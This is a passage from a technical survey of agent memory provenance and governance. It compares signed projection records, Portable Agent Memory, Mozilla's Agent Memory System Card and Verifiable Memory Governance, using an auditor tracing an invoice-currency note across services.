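An auditor of the session 6 invoice needs the projection as well as the stored note, but Infantado and Leroux do not require systems to keep a copy of the projection or log ordinary reads. A second individual Internet-Draft, *Signed Memory Projection Records for Verifiable AI Context Delivery* (Ferro and Schrock, 2026), proposes that the program passing memories to a model sign a record of what it sent. The record contains hashes of the search request, the selection rules, each source record in order, the exact text made from each, and the complete text. It also gives the number of records the program left out and the reasons, such as lack of space.

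An auditor could use the text and this record to confirm the exact wording that the program sent in session 6. The signed search results in MutMem cover only the previous step, showing which records the search returned. Ferro and Schrock don't claim that the model received or used the text, and every record must include a statement of this limit.

The format also requires each piece of text to come from one source record by a fixed procedure. "Billing: euros, 30 days" doesn't fit because a program condensed it from two notes, so a developer would first have to save it as its own record.

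### Portable Agent Memory: identifiers computed from content

Ravindran (2026), in *Portable Agent Memory*, proposes a file format for moving memory between agents that run on different models. The format sorts entries into events, facts, skills, current tasks, and the agent's persona and preferences. Each entry lists its parents, which are the entries it came from. Its identifier is a hash of everything else in the entry, including the parents' identifiers and the creation time.

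The identifier and the content hash are therefore the same thing. Changing one letter of the designer's message changes its identifier, which breaks the link from every fact derived from the message. An importing program recomputes all the identifiers, checks that every parent is present and that the links form no loops, and verifies a signature over the whole set of entries. Ravindran altered 1,000 fields, and the check caught every change, as it should with a sound hash function.

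However, as Ravindran describes the format, the signature doesn't cover the name and model of the exporting agent, which an auditor would want it to cover. Someone could change them to make the memory appear to come from a different agent, and the file would still pass the signature check.

Ravindran's own example would also fail DerivAudit's support test. The example records the fact that ACME Corp reported revenue of $4.2 billion, and the fact's only parent is an event in which a user asked for a financial summary. The hashes match, but the request contains no revenue figure.

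On import, software ranks the entries, drops or shortens the less relevant ones, and places the result in the new model's context. When Ravindran cut the space for 42 entries to a quarter, the software included 12 verbatim and 15 in shortened form, and presumably dropped the other 15. The sample text for the model also lacks identifiers, so if the new agent reads "ACME Corp reported revenue" and saves its own note about it, the note won't link to the old entry unless the surrounding software adds the link.

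In a pilot with 50 tasks, agents that received another model's memory did 84 to 88% as well as the original agent, compared with 35% for agents without it. These figures show that the memory remained useful after the move, but they don't measure whether anyone could still trace it.

### The invoice note moves to a new service

Suppose the designer changes services after session 4, when M1 reads "Client wants invoices in euros".

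1. The old service exports M1 with its version, its scope and the designer's original message.
2. The new service stores the note as K7, because it gives every record a local identifier.
3. In May, Halden sends an email asking for dollars, and the agent edits K7 to "Client wants invoices in dollars".

| Test | M1 and K7 on import | M1 and K7 after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Same text | Yes | No |
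| Same identifier | No | No |
| Unbroken version history | Only if the import log names M1 and its version | Only if the import log names M1 and its version |
| Same claim | Yes, if K7 is still filed under Halden | No |
| Same source evidence | Yes, but an auditor needs the message or its hash to confirm it | No, the dollar request comes from a new email |

After the edit, the record can pass only the version history test, and only if the import log contains a line such as "K7 created from M1, version 2". Without that line, K7 appears to have begun on the day of the move. An auditor who asks why the agent billed in euros in April would find K7's first version but could not trace it back to M1's history.

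The third row would be easier to verify if the new service also stored the hash from Portable Agent Memory. Anyone with the exported entry could then recompute the hash and confirm which entry K7 came from. The edited note would become a second entry, with the first entry and Halden's email as its parents.

Parent links in this format have no types, though, so an auditor can't tell whether the dollar note replaced the euro note or merely drew on it. PROV makes this distinction by marking revisions. Ravindran also includes no status for outdated facts, so the next export could list both currencies as current. *MELD* (2026), a protocol for merging the memories of several agents, also identifies entries by their content, but it adds typed links and gives each claim a status and a validity period.

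Moving notes back to the old service causes further trouble. The old service may still have M1 in euros when K7 arrives in dollars. If nobody kept the mapping between them, the service would store K7 as a new record and hold two contradictory notes, much as it held M1 and M3. Even an unedited note could return with a different identifier, because the creation time is part of the hash and the new service might export the note with its own creation time.

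Even a perfect transfer wouldn't guarantee the same behavior. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) points out that a new model may interpret another model's notes differently. An auditor therefore needs to know which model read K7 and which version of K7 it read.

### The Agent Memory System Card

Someone choosing a memory service would want to know about such gaps in advance. Mozilla's post *Memory should be sovereign, and measurable* introduces the Agent Memory System Card, a template for documenting a whole memory system, as a model card documents a model. Mozilla is developing it with Mila, an AI research institute. Downes (2026) dates the post to 3 December 2026 in a commentary with the same title.

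The overview at the top of the card covers six topics:

- evidence that the system improves performance
- evidence that it keeps information from unauthorized users and applications
- how users can inspect, edit and permanently delete memories
- how users control what it remembers
- how they can export memories
- what control they have over where memories are stored

The rest of the card documents the system's architecture, memory lifecycle, privacy controls and governance. Mozilla leaves readers to weigh the evidence and doesn't rate systems itself.

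An auditor could learn from a completed card what a service can show. A card for ChatGPT, if one existed, might include whether users can see what the memory held on an earlier date, which is unclear from OpenAI's help pages. A card for Claude Managed Agents could include the fact that versions may disappear after 30 days, so that a deployer sets up exports before it needs them. But the six topics don't include provenance or version history, so a provider could complete the overview without mentioning either. Mozilla opened a three-week comment period in which readers can propose additions.

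The card can't settle the dispute over Halden's invoice. The auditor's questions, such as which version of M1 the model read, all concern one record, and the auditor can answer them only from logs and saved versions. Similarly, even if the card lists deletion as removing all copies of a memory, confirming this for Vera's epilepsy means searching for remaining copies. HEAMS, an open-source benchmark that Mozilla recommends for filling in the card, can provide measurements of the system as a whole, but not of one person's data.

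So far, Mozilla has published only a draft template and a completed card for a fictional system.

### Verifiable Memory Governance

Lin and colleagues set out what a system should be able to demonstrate, instead of what its provider should document. Their framework, Verifiable Memory Governance, has five properties, which they call primitives:

- *Write authorization*: every record comes from an authenticated source with permission to write it.
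- *Provenance visibility*: an auditor can look up each record's full lineage, back through summaries and merges to the original write.
- *Principal-scoped retrieval*: a search returns only records that the person or agent asking may see.
- *Rollbackability*: the operator can restore the store exactly as it was at an earlier time.
- *Verified forgetting*: after a deletion, tests show that the content can't be recovered from logs, summaries, indexes or copies elsewhere.

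Four of these properties build on one another. Verified forgetting requires rollbackability, which requires provenance. Provenance in turn requires write authorization, because a lineage that starts with an unidentified writer can't establish where a record came from. Scoped retrieval is not part of this sequence. Lin and colleagues found that provenance is still rare in published designs and recommend building it before the properties that rely on it.

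Two of the definitions conflict if taken literally. Lin and colleagues write rollbackability as

rollback(M_t, t₀) = M_t₀, for every earlier time t₀

where M_t is the entire store at time t. An exact rollback would bring back anything erased since, such as the record of Vera's epilepsy, and verified forgetting would fail. The definition needs an exception for erased content, like the employer's list of erased identifiers.

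### Identifiers, deletions and implementations

| Proposal | Do identifiers survive export? | Do deletions reach exported copies? | Has anyone implemented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet-Draft on memory records | Recommended, or a documented mapping | Not automatically, but the new system can subscribe to deletion events | Yes, its smallest profile, as sample code |
| Signed projection records | Doesn't move records | Not covered | Yes, two parties |
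| Portable Agent Memory | Yes, until someone changes the entry | No mechanism described | Yes, its author |
| Agent Memory System Card | The provider describes how export works | The provider describes how deletion works | Draft template and fictional example |
| Verifiable Memory Governance | Not specified | Required | Definitions only |

Infantado and Leroux come closest to a working method for deletions. Their design optionally lets a system subscribe to another's log and receive each new event it is authorized to see. If the designer deletes M1, the old service would notify the new one, which could look up M1 in its import log and delete K7. The new service isn't required to do this, and it can't if it never recorded that K7 was M1. A list of erased identifiers sent to meet a legal erasure duty would fail for the same reason.

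Ravindran handles deletion less convincingly. A redacted entry keeps its place in the graph, but a token replaces its content, and authorized parties can use the token to recover the original. Ravindran thinks this satisfies erasure requirements, but recoverable content hasn't been erased. Redaction should also break the hashes. If the entry keeps its identifier, the identifier no longer matches the content, and if it gets a new one, its descendants point to an entry that no longer exists. Ravindran doesn't explain how the format avoids both problems.

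The existing code provides little evidence that records can move between independent systems. Infantado and Leroux's sample code covers a profile that doesn't require export. Ravindran's Python library passes its 54 tests, but these check one implementation against itself. Ferro and Schrock went further by having two separately written programs produce the same example record, and the outputs matched byte for byte. The exercise also exposed two places where the specification was too vague, and the current version corrects both.

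*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) calls for benchmarks that test whether memory can move between systems with its behavior and governance intact. A small first version could export a note from one vendor's service, import it into another's, edit it there, and delete the original. It would then check whether the second service can still identify the source and whether it receives notice of the deletion.
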